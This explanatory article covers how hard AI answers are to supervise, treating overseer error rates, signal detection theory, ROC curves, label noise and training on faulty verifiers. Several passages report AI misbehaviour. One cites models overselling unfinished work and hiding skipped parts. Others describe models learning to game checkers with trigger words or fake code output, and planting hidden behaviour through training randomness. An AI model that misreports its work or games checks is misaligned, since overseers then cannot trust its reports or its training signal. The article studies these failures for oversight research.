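# Measuring how hard an AI answer is to supervise: overseer errors, checking time, required evidence and agreement

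## What does it mean for an answer to be hard to supervise?

Supervision difficulty is how hard it is to judge correctly whether an answer is right. Judging an answer can be much harder or much easier than producing a right answer to the same question. Developers train and test AI models largely by collecting judgments of the models' answers from people or other models. If the judges cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the test results mislead the developers, and models trained on the judgments learn the judges' mistakes. Much of the writing on the subject comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

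A solver is the person or model that produced an answer. An overseer, often called a "checker" or "verifier", is the person or model that judges whether the answer is right. The overseer's verdict is a label, in the simplest case "right" or "wrong". To find out whether an overseer judges well, an experimenter compares the overseer's labels with reference labels, which are the best available verdicts on the answers. A reference label may come from an answer key, a computer test or a panel of specialists, and it can be wrong.

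Supervision difficulty is how hard it is for a stated kind of overseer to judge a given answer correctly. Solving difficulty is how hard it is to produce a right answer, which researchers usually measure by the share of solvers who succeed or the time they need. Unlike solving difficulty, supervision difficulty depends on which answer is being judged. If the question is what 17 times 24 makes, anyone can reject the answer 5 at a glance. Most people would have to do the multiplication to reject 418, because it is close to the correct answer, 408, and has the same last digit.

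### Four combinations

Factoring a large number is hard to do and easy to check. RSA-260 is a 260-digit number, made by multiplying two secret primes and published as a challenge. The engineer Eric Lu found the primes in September 2026. The computation took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines, at an estimated cost of $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). Checking the answer takes almost no effort because anyone who has one factor can get the other by a single division, as ilSoftware.it's *RSA-260 fattorizzato dopo 35 anni* (2026) explains. An even larger number, RSA-896, was factored in the same month after about 30 processor-years, Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* (2026) reports. Both computations used published methods, which need steeply more computation as the number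 grows, while the check stays trivial.

An essay full of factual claims can take longer to check than to write. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay on which tasks AI can learn, gives this example. A language model, or a writer who knows the subject, can produce such a text quickly. The overseer has to check every claim before judging the text "all correct", because one false claim would make that verdict wrong. If there are forty claims and each takes five minutes to look up, checking them takes more than three hours.

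Adding two two-digit numbers is easy on both counts, while the proof of the four-colour theorem that Alfred Kempe published in 1879 is hard on both. The theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kempe's argument was ingenious, and mathematicians generally accepted it until Percy Heawood found a gap in 1890.

These cases show that the difficulty of solving a problem is an unreliable guide to the difficulty of supervising its answer. If a researcher sorts problems by how often solvers succeed, the factoring problem counts as hard even though its labels are practically certain, and the essay may count as easy even though its labels are doubtful. Experiments are needed to find out how often the two difficulties rise together in practice.

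### Why training depends on supervision difficulty

Many AI models learn partly from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce more outputs like the well-rated ones. The ratings are the only information the training procedure has about whether an output is right. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that people who can evaluate a kind of work can use their evaluations to improve a model, either by training it directly on them or by trying out changes and keeping the ones that help.

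An invented example shows how this dependence can be harmful. Suppose a model answers a hundred questions in a cautious style and gets 60 right. Its mistakes are obvious, so overseers accept only 4 of the 40 wrong answers. In a confident style it gets 40 right, but its mistakes look convincing, so overseers accept 48 of the 60 wrong answers. If overseers also accept every right answer, they approve 64 cautious answers and 88 confident ones. Training on approval therefore favours the confident style, which is right less often, only because overseers accept more of its wrong answers.

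In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that optimising for human approval generally has this effect. The errors that remain after training tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch, and further training could make them even harder to spot.

Some informal evidence supports this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes a researcher's work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models often oversold unfinished work and skipped parts without saying so, mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check with a program. Other AI models that reviewed the work could also be fooled, because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. The researcher suspects that the main cause is how developers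 grade hard-to-check tasks during training. This is one person's experience with unusually demanding projects, and newer models have since replaced these two. The tasks were often hard both to solve and to check, so the observations cannot separate the effects of the two difficulties.

Easy-to-hard generalization is one possible way around unreliable labels. A developer trains a model only on easier problems with reliable labels and hopes that it will also succeed on hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, when the real aim is for it to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They point out that nobody can measure this transfer directly without some way to evaluate the real task. A problem that is easy to solve may still have an unreliable label, so studies of easy-to-hard generalization have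 to divide their data by supervision difficulty rather than by how hard the problems are to solve.

### The asymmetry of verification

Wei calls the gap between the two difficulties the asymmetry of verification, meaning that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A Sudoku takes a long time to fill in but only a moment to check. A solver may have to go through hundreds of pages to answer a question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about obscure facts on the web, while an overseer with a proposed answer can search directly for whether it fits the question's conditions. Other tasks are close to symmetric. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing a new one.

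Wei gives the essay and a novel diet as examples of tasks where checking is slower than proposing. Anybody can recommend eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that benefits people in general would take years. The diet differs slightly from the essay, because solving the task means proposing a diet that works. That may be very hard, even though proposing a diet is easy. The example does show that wrong or untested answers can be far easier to produce than to refute.

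Wei observes that people can increase the asymmetry by doing some work in advance. A competition mathematics problem becomes trivial to check once the overseer has the answer key, and tests with good coverage save the overseer from tediously reading code. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players settles many answers, but the overseer still has to look up an obscure name.

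Wei concludes from this that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is "proportional" to how easily people or programs can verify solutions to it. He calls this verifier's law and breaks verifiability down into five properties.

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- Fast to verify: an overseer can check a solution in a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: overseers can check many solutions at the same time.
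- Low noise: the outcome of the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Only some of these properties affect whether a single judgment is correct. Speed, scale and a fine-grained ranking mostly determine how much a model can learn in a given amount of training. Low noise is the closest to supervision difficulty, because it means that the verdict matches the quality of the answer. Agreement on what counts as good also matters, because there is no clear reference label without it. A task can score well on speed and scale but badly on low noise. If thousands of hurried raters approve persuasive mistakes, for example, the task is easy to train on but teaches the model to persuade.

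As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because it means that researchers have mostly measured progress on verifiable tasks. The word "proportional" is also loose, since Wei gives no unit for either quantity. The law is best read as saying that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify, which fits how reinforcement learning works.

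### Is checking easier than producing?

Some researchers hold that checking is generally easier than producing. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, argued for this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Leike's most quantitative example is academic review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviews of three hours each take 12, and the reviewers' decisions still contain a good deal of signal. Leike draws the conclusion only for the task of writing a paper that gets into the conference. Twelve hours of reviewing may not be enough to tell whether a paper advances knowledge.

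Theory also suggests that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalized the popular belief that finding true statements about a program's behaviour is harder than checking statements supplied by someone else.

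The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that using NP to argue that checking is easier than producing is close to circular. A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so the argument shows at most that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

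The counterexample is limited because Turing's result rules out a single method that works for every program, while an overseer usually has to judge only the program at hand. If that program is too tangled to follow, the overseer can reject it and ask for a simpler one or a proof that it stops. This works as long as the overseer is free to refuse and the solver can produce something clearer.

Wentworth also has a more practical argument. A buyer tries out a desk and chair, finds them comfortable, and learns only after months of neck pain that the screen sat at a bad angle. The buyer could have checked the angle in a minute but did not know that it mattered. On this view, most of the expertise in many fields lies in knowing what to look at, so an overseer without that expertise cannot check well, even if each check is simple. Checking can be easier than producing, as judging a chair is easier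 than building one, and still be too hard to do reliably. For training, whether the verdicts are correct matters more than whether checking is easier than producing.

Computer security is a harder case for the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Critics of the claim say that writing secure software is easier than verifying that it is secure. The reply is that an overseer need not search the whole program alone. Another person or an AI model can point to a suspected flaw, and the overseer can usually confirm a correct report quickly, sometimes by carrying out the attack. But certifying that a program has no flaws means ruling them out in every part of the program and for every input. Fixing each reported flaw and asking for the next one does not establish this, because the person or model may stop finding flaws while some remain. Such help can therefore make wrong answers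 much easier to reject without making right answers equally easy to accept, which is one reason to count an overseer's errors separately on right and wrong answers.

Leike names cases where checking is harder than producing the work. It is easier to write one's own signature than to tell whether a given signature is genuine. Answers designed to deceive may also be much harder to judge than honest ones. For example, a person can plant a hidden behaviour in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick will pass the training code. Leike also leaves open how much of the advantage of checking remains when the overseer can't run the code because it might be dangerous. Rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a related note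 by a member of the AI Security Institute's staff, suggests that some tasks may be hard to judge partly because they lack safe ways to try things out and observe the result.

### Fuzzy tasks and flawed judgment

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish how hard an answer is to supervise from how vague the question is. They first place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as saying what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

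Bowkis and colleagues also distinguish tasks by how hard they are to supervise. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is a fuzzy task, because nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a bus, but people can easily judge the answers. Bowkis and colleagues treat ordinary writing the same way, as fuzzy but easy enough to supervise that human feedback gives a reliable training signal. They define a fuzzy task as hard to supervise when human judgment about whether an output is correct is systematically flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed must carry light waves, although evidence for it was lacking. They are mainly concerned with judging whether a new AI system is safe, which may require people to weigh many experiments that share the same hidden assumptions.

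The word "systematically" matters in this definition because adding overseers reduces random errors but not errors they all share. Suppose an overseer redoes the whole 900-digit sum but gives the wrong verdict one time in ten through random slips. Three such overseers who slip independently and decide by majority are wrong less than 3% of the time. Another overseer relies on casting out nines, an old shortcut that compares the digit totals of the numbers. Swapping two digits of a sum leaves its digit total unchanged, so this overseer accepts every wrong answer of that kind. A hundred overseers using the same shortcut would accept these answers unanimously, and a solver that learns from their votes would not be penalized for swapping digits.

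The sum is also a crisp task, as was Kempe's proof, so clear criteria alone do not protect an overseer from systematic error, though they do improve the chance of discovering it later. Good reference labels are scarce for fuzzy tasks, which hampers research on how to supervise them. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels do not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had nothing to improve. If so, the tasks that researchers can score are not representative of the tasks they worry about.

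### A property of a combination

How hard an answer is to supervise depends on the overseer as well as the task. Bowkis and colleagues, who write about hard-to-supervise tasks, propose experiments on tasks that are easy for an expert to supervise and hard for a non-expert. The difficulty also depends on time. An overseer with an hour can check the 900-digit sum by adding the numbers again, but may have to cast out nines if there is only a minute.

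How hard an answer is to supervise can depend most of all on the evidence that comes with it. Someone with a computer can produce a 260-digit number with exactly two prime factors in moments by multiplying two primes. An overseer who receives only the number faces the same kind of problem that took thousands of processor-days for RSA-260. If the solver also provides the two primes, the overseer only has to multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime. Evidence may also be about how an answer was produced. Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it, and notes that people who review a colleague's research often have good reason to think the colleague was honestly trying, but may lack such a reason with an AI model.

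How hard an answer is to supervise depends on the question, the answer itself, the overseer, and the time and evidence available, so a figure for it means little unless all five are stated. Four measurements describe this difficulty: how often overseers accept wrong answers and reject right ones, how long they take to check, what evidence they need to judge reliably, and how much they agree with one another.

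## How should an overseer's errors be counted?

An overseer can err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. To count these errors, an experimenter sorts the overseer's verdicts by reference label. Suppose an overseer accepts 90 of 100 right answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones.

| | Reference label "right" | Reference label "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | 90 (correct acceptances) | 30 (false acceptances) |
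| Overseer rejects | 10 (false rejections) | 70 (correct rejections) |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts, here 30%. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that the overseer rejects, here 10%. Many papers instead report the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of right answers accepted (90%), and the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of wrong answers rejected (70%). Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference label, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the TNR, is also 80% here because the sample contains as many right answers as wrong ones. All these figures depend on the reference labels being correct, because a mistaken label puts an answer in the wrong column.

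The false acceptance rate differs from the share of accepted answers that are wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. The overseer in the table accepted 120 answers, of which 30 were wrong, so that share is 25%, while the false acceptance rate is 30%. If wrong answers became more common but no more convincing, the share would rise while the false acceptance rate stayed at 30%.

Papers also differ on whether accepting or rejecting an answer counts as positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, uses "false positive" for a wrong answer that a checker accepts. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) uses the same term for a valid claim that a critic flags as wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also treats rejection as positive, so its "hit" is a rejected wrong answer and its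 "false alarm" is a rejected right one. A "false positive rate of 2%" can therefore describe an overseer that accepts 2% of wrong answers or one that rejects 2% of right answers, so readers have to check which answers the rate is a percentage of.

### Why accuracy misleads when right answers are rare

Suppose the same overseer judges 1,000 answers, of which only 50 are right. It accepts 45 of the right answers and 285 of the 950 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 71%. An overseer that rejects everything without reading it has an accuracy of 95%. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to using accuracy for scientific discovery, where valid solutions are typically rare. Balanced accuracy removes the problem, because the overseer that rejects everything has a TPR of 0% and a TNR of 100%, which average to 50%, the same score as tossing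 a coin.

Ranking overseers by accuracy can also put the worse of two useful overseers first. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that looked for rule violations in 1,000 model responses, 83 of which contained one. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but judge A had the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%. A judge that never reported a violation would have had an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either.

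Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because they want to use judges to compare models. If a share x of a model's answers is right, the overseer accepts a share

TPR · x + FAR · (1 − x),

where FAR is the false acceptance rate. If x rises by some amount, the accepted share rises by that amount times TPR − FAR. This factor is called Youden's J, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The overseer in the table has a J of 0.6, so it shrinks a real difference of 20 percentage points between two models to 12. In 100,000 simulated comparisons among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy.

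The argument assumes that an overseer makes errors at the same rates on every model's answers. In the earlier example of a cautious and a confident style, overseers accepted 10% of the wrong cautious answers and 80% of the wrong confident ones, which reversed the ranking. No single J describes such an overseer, and an average over both styles would hide the reversal. An experimenter comparing two models needs the overseer's error rates on each model's answers.

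### Separating ability from leaning

Balanced accuracy does not show which mistake an overseer tends to make. The overseer in the table is lenient. A strict overseer might accept 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Both have a balanced accuracy of 80%, but the lenient one accepts three times as many wrong answers and rejects a third as many right ones.

Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception, separates an overseer's ability to tell right from wrong from its leaning towards one verdict. In the theory, each answer gives the overseer an impression of how right it looks. The impressions of wrong answers form a bell curve, and those of right answers form a second bell curve of the same width, centred higher. The overseer accepts every answer whose impression exceeds a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced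 "d-prime"). The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the centres. If acceptance is the positive verdict, the formulas are

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FAR)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. z(90%) is 1.28, z(70%) is 0.52, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28. The lenient overseer has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.52, about 1.8, and a criterion of −0.38. The strict overseer has a d′ of 0.52 + 1.28, also about 1.8, and a criterion of +0.38. The two are equally able and lean equally far in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive verdict, which would reverse the sign of each criterion.

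Some real checkers also tend to accept wrong answers, while others tend to reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for a language model that judged answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and for AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers. The last three columns below are calculated from those rates.

| Overseer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
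|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (invented) | 30% | 10% | 80% | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Strict (invented) | 10% | 30% | 80% | 1.8 | +0.4 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 75% | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 79% | 2.3 | +0.9 |

The wrong answers in the AceMath test were artificially corrupted, so its higher d′ may only mean that they were easier to spot.

An overseer with a low d′ needs more skill or better evidence, while one with a badly placed criterion only needs to move its threshold. Chen and colleagues observed a shift in criterion in an experiment where five language models audited restaurant recommendations on 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, the models could always see a review that revealed the violation. The experimenters varied the account of checking steps that came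 with each recommendation, from none to a long one stating that the requirement in question had been verified.

When nothing showed which restaurant each review described, the overseers rejected 99% of the wrong recommendations without an account and all of them with the longest one. But with the longest account they also rejected 60% of the right recommendations, up from 39%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while d′ rose from 2.4 to 2.7. Chen and colleagues conclude that the overseers had become more suspicious rather than less able. Because right and wrong recommendations were equally common, balanced accuracy also fell by ten points. Balanced accuracy therefore depends on both ability and leaning, and for a given d′ it is highest when the threshold lies midway between the two curves.

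The d′ values in this experiment are less certain than the error rates. When an overseer rejects every wrong answer, the formula gives an infinite d′, so Chen and colleagues applied a standard correction to get a finite one. The corrected value depends partly on how many wrong answers the test contained. To measure a change in ability well, an experiment needs wrong answers that overseers sometimes miss.

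### What a full trade-off curve adds

A single pair of error rates describes an overseer at one threshold. If the overseer also gives its confidence that each answer is right, the experimenter can calculate both error rates at other thresholds afterwards, for example by counting as accepted only the answers with a confidence above 90, then those above 80. Plotting the TPR against the false acceptance rate at each threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An ROC curve can also be drawn for a model that only answers "accept" or "reject". Nie and colleagues collected many independent verdicts from the same model on each answer and used the share of rejections as a score.

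The area under the curve, or AUROC, is a common summary. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An overseer that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. If the two bell curves have equal width, a d′ of 1.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90, and the lenient and strict overseers fall on the same curve.

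Two points cannot show whether that is true of real overseers. Impressions of wrong answers may vary more than those of right ones, because some mistakes are glaring and others are well hidden. The curve is then lopsided, and d′ depends on the threshold used to compute it. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, a study of three language models over 168,000 trials, Cacioli (2026) argues for fitting statistical models with unequal widths for this reason. Cacioli also found that temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, does not work like a threshold, because changing it altered the models' ability to discriminate as well as their criterion.

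The curve also shows how an overseer performs at the threshold somebody intends to use. Suppose a laboratory is willing to reject only 5% of right answers. With equal-width bell curves and a d′ of 1.8, an overseer that accepts 95% of right answers also accepts about 44% of wrong ones. The area under this overseer's curve is 0.90, which averages over many thresholds that the laboratory would never choose. Two overseers with the same area can differ greatly at the threshold the laboratory would use.

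None of this helps if an overseer is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model qwen3-next-80b reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. For Gemma-3-27b, the averages were 75.6 and 91.3. A developer could send Gemma's low-confidence rejections to a person, but could not pick out qwen's mistakes this way.

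### How many accepted answers per right one?

People often use an overseer to decide which answers deserve a closer look. The cost of the closer look depends on how many answers the overseer accepts for each right one it keeps. Let p be the share of right answers and FNR (for "false negative rate") the false rejection rate. Of all the answers, a share p(1 − FNR) is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)(1 − TNR) is wrong and accepted. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds up the same two parts to get the total share accepted. Dividing that total by the share that is right and accepted gives

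accepted answers per right answer kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

Nie and colleagues use this formula to measure how much work their error-finding system OSVerify leaves for human experts.

If 5% of 2,000 answers are right and an overseer rejects 5% of the right ones, it accepts 95 of the 100 right answers. If its TNR is 90%, it also accepts 190 of the 1,900 wrong answers, so the reviewers read 285 answers, or 3 for each right one they find. If its TNR is 50%, it accepts 950 wrong answers, and the reviewers read 11 answers for each right one. Without an overseer, they would read 20.

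The share of right answers matters just as much. If it drops from 5% to 1%, the number of answers that reviewers must read to find each right one rises from 3 to more than 11 for the overseer with a TNR of 90%, although its error rates have not changed. An overseer that worked well on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers can therefore leave its reviewers with too many wrong answers to read on a harder problem, where fewer answers are right.

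The formula doesn't count the right answers that the overseer rejects. With p at 5%, the strict overseer leaves 3.7 answers to read per right one kept, compared with 7.3 for the lenient overseer, but it keeps only 70 of every 100 right answers, while the lenient one keeps 90. An overseer that accepted a single, obviously right answer and rejected everything else would get a perfect score of 1, so the figure is useful only alongside the false rejection rate. The formula also treats every review as equal work, though a convincing wrong answer may take much longer to refute than an obviously wrong one.

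The chance that an accepted answer is right is one divided by this figure, and that chance limits how much repeated attempts can help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a program that draws several answers to the same problem from a model and submits a random one of those a verifier accepts. With few draws, the program does almost as well as if the verifier never accepted a wrong answer, because false acceptances lower its success rate by at most the number of draws times the false acceptance rate. With many draws, it nearly always has something to submit, and its success rate approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time and the verifier has a TNR of 90% and an FNR of 5%, that share is one in three, however many answers the program draws.

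When few answers are wrong, an overseer's rejections are less reliable than its acceptances. Gutiérrez calculates the share of flagged claims that are invalid. Suppose 50 claims out of 1,000 are invalid, and critics flag 90% of those and 10% of the valid ones. They correctly flag 45 claims and mistakenly flag 95, so only about a third of the flagged claims are invalid. Auditing a mostly correct text therefore requires very few false rejections. The same applies to false acceptances when someone searches a mostly wrong set of answers.

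### Fixing one error rate and minimising the other

A user who can estimate how much harm each kind of error does can choose the threshold with the least total harm. Chen and colleagues work this out for 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong. Without an account of checking steps, their overseers would miss 7 errors and reject 195 correct recommendations. With a detailed account, they would miss none and reject 300. The detailed account reduces total harm only if a missed error is more than 15 times as harmful as a false rejection.

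The harm from one of the errors is often hard to quantify. The Neyman–Pearson rule, from a 1933 paper by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, sets an upper limit on the rate of the error that the user most needs to avoid, and then makes the other error rate as low as possible.

In a search for rare discoveries, false rejection is the worse error. Experts will read whatever the overseer accepts, so a false acceptance takes up some of their time, but nobody looks again at a rejected proof. Nie and colleagues therefore cap the false rejection rate and maximise the true negative rate (TNR). Maximising the TNR is important because expert time is scarce. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, drawn from about 4,000 attempted problems, and that about half of the manuscripts were unverified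 at release.

Labelling training data usually calls for the opposite choice. If the developer trains only on accepted answers, nobody reviews them again, and the model learns from every wrong answer that was accepted. A false rejection wastes a right answer, which matters little if the model can produce many more. The developer should therefore set a limit on false acceptances and keep as many right answers as that limit allows.

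Even an overseer with a low false acceptance rate can produce many wrong labels if most of the answers it checks are wrong. Suppose an overseer accepts 70% of right answers and only 1% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, about 1.4% of the accepted ones are wrong. If 5% are right, as may happen on hard problems, about 21% of the accepted ones are wrong. A developer who wants equally accurate labels on easy and hard problems has to set a much lower limit on the false acceptance rate for the hard ones.

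Very low error rates are also hard to establish. If an overseer accepts none of 100 randomly chosen wrong answers, its actual false acceptance rate could still be about 3%. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which attacks automatic checkers with generated answers, similarly warns that a measured rate of zero holds only for the cases generated and that other answers may still get through.

Experimenters should choose the threshold on different answers from the ones they use to report the result. Nie and colleagues demonstrate this on proofs from the Putnam mathematics competition, with 16 verdicts per proof from the model gpt-oss-120b. When they picked the threshold on the test proofs themselves, voting rejected 38% of the wrong proofs while keeping false rejections within 5%. They then picked it on 100 separate right proofs, using a procedure designed to keep false rejections within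 that limit with 90% confidence. The procedure allowed the overseer to reject at most one of those 100 proofs, and the resulting threshold rejected none of the 58 wrong proofs in the test. Part of the drop comes from the safety margin. A larger set of right proofs would allow a smaller margin, but experimenters have few right answers where discoveries are rare.

### How the two errors damage training labels

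False rejections waste data unevenly across problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Data filtered by such a checker would contain fewer hard problems, and a model trained on it could look weak on them for that reason alone. If the developer also uses rejected answers as examples of what to avoid, the model learns to avoid some right answers.

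Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic checker in place of human raters. The checker rewards a right answer with a probability equal to its true positive rate (TPR), and a wrong one with a probability equal to its false acceptance rate. The difference between the two rates, Youden's J, is how much more reward a right answer earns on average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that if the checker's errors are random, the model improves when J is above zero, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is below zero. Training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker.

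On this theory, the lenient and the strict overseer, both with a J of 0.6, should lead to the same final result. Rad and colleagues confirmed the turning point at zero in programming experiments, but also found that the two kinds of error had different effects. Gupta and Joshi give the scores at a J of 0.3 as 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The gap between the two kinds of error is modest and comes from one small model. The errors were also random, so the model could not learn to cause them.

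The gap can become much larger when errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that was perfect except for errors they had added deliberately. When the checker rejected right answers written in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to include the word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", one model learned to write fake code with made-up output, and its arithmetic collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that this model's final success rate was 0.6%, compared with 64.3% with "Certainly" and 85.6% with a perfect checker.

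These results follow from what the training rewards. The model is rewarded when a wrong answer is accepted, so false acceptances spread, while false rejections earn it nothing and tend to disappear. A low false acceptance rate at the start is therefore little protection. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers, because the outcome depended on how easily the model could learn what triggered false acceptances and what else it learned along with that.

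Planted faults are easier to exploit than many natural ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the effect of existing gaps in test suites for code. These errors are not random, since the same faulty program passes every time. Yet the amount of wrong code that earned a reward stayed flat during training, and the models still improved. A false acceptance seems to do the most damage when one learnable habit triggers it on many problems, because a model can generalise little from a gap in the tests for a single task.

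False rejections can also do lasting harm. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) points out that rule-based checkers in mathematics often reject right answers because of their format, which deprives the model of learning signal. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with such a checker ended at 51.8 points, compared with 54.5 when the experimenters repaired the false rejections. A model can recover from a false rejection only by giving the right answer in another way that the checker accepts, and on a hard problem it may rarely reach the right answer at all.

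## Where do the right answers come from when overseers are tested?

To calculate an overseer's error rates, an experimenter has to know which answers are right. For an easy question, an answer key or a careful second look is enough. But when an answer is hard to supervise, whoever writes its reference label faces the same difficulty as the overseer. Reference labels are therefore least reliable for hard-to-supervise answers, where researchers most need to measure overseers' errors.

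Mistakes in the labels can make a good overseer look bad. Suppose 100 answers carry the label "wrong", but 20 of them are right. An overseer that never errs accepts those 20, and the experimenter records a false acceptance rate of 20%. More generally, if a share e of the answers labelled "wrong" is really right, and the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, then

measured false acceptance rate = (1 − e) · FAR + e · TPR.

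If 20% of the answers labeled wrong are actually right, an overseer that accepts 10% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones will have a measured rate of accepting wrong answers of 26%. If the overseer and the labeler make the same mistakes, the measured rate can be far too low. For example, anyone who accepted Kempe's flawed proof of the four color theorem in 1885 agreed with the best reference label of the time, because mathematicians didn't learn of the error until 1890.

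Researchers have tried to get better labels by using more specialised experts, asking questions whose answers can be computed, waiting for the actual outcome, planting errors themselves, and letting others dispute the labels.

### Experts and computed answers

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists recheck problems from their own subfields in six question sets that developers use to test AI models. Of 308 apparent model errors, the reviewers found that only 19 were real. In 194 cases the question or its reference solution was faulty, and in 95 the automatic grader had rejected a right answer. One grader, for example, gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal.

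Experts had written some of the faulty questions. In CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems by condensed matter physicists, the reviewers repaired 29 questions and dropped one. Many of the faults were unstated assumptions. In another set, the answer to one question was the energy of a magnetic system, but the question didn't specify which of two common conventions to use. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The question's writer may never notice the omission, because one convention seems obvious.

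On four of the six sets, the reviewers looked only at questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. This can reveal right answers that were marked wrong because of a bad reference label, but not wrong answers that were accepted because of one. To find those, reviewers would also have to recheck a random sample of accepted answers.

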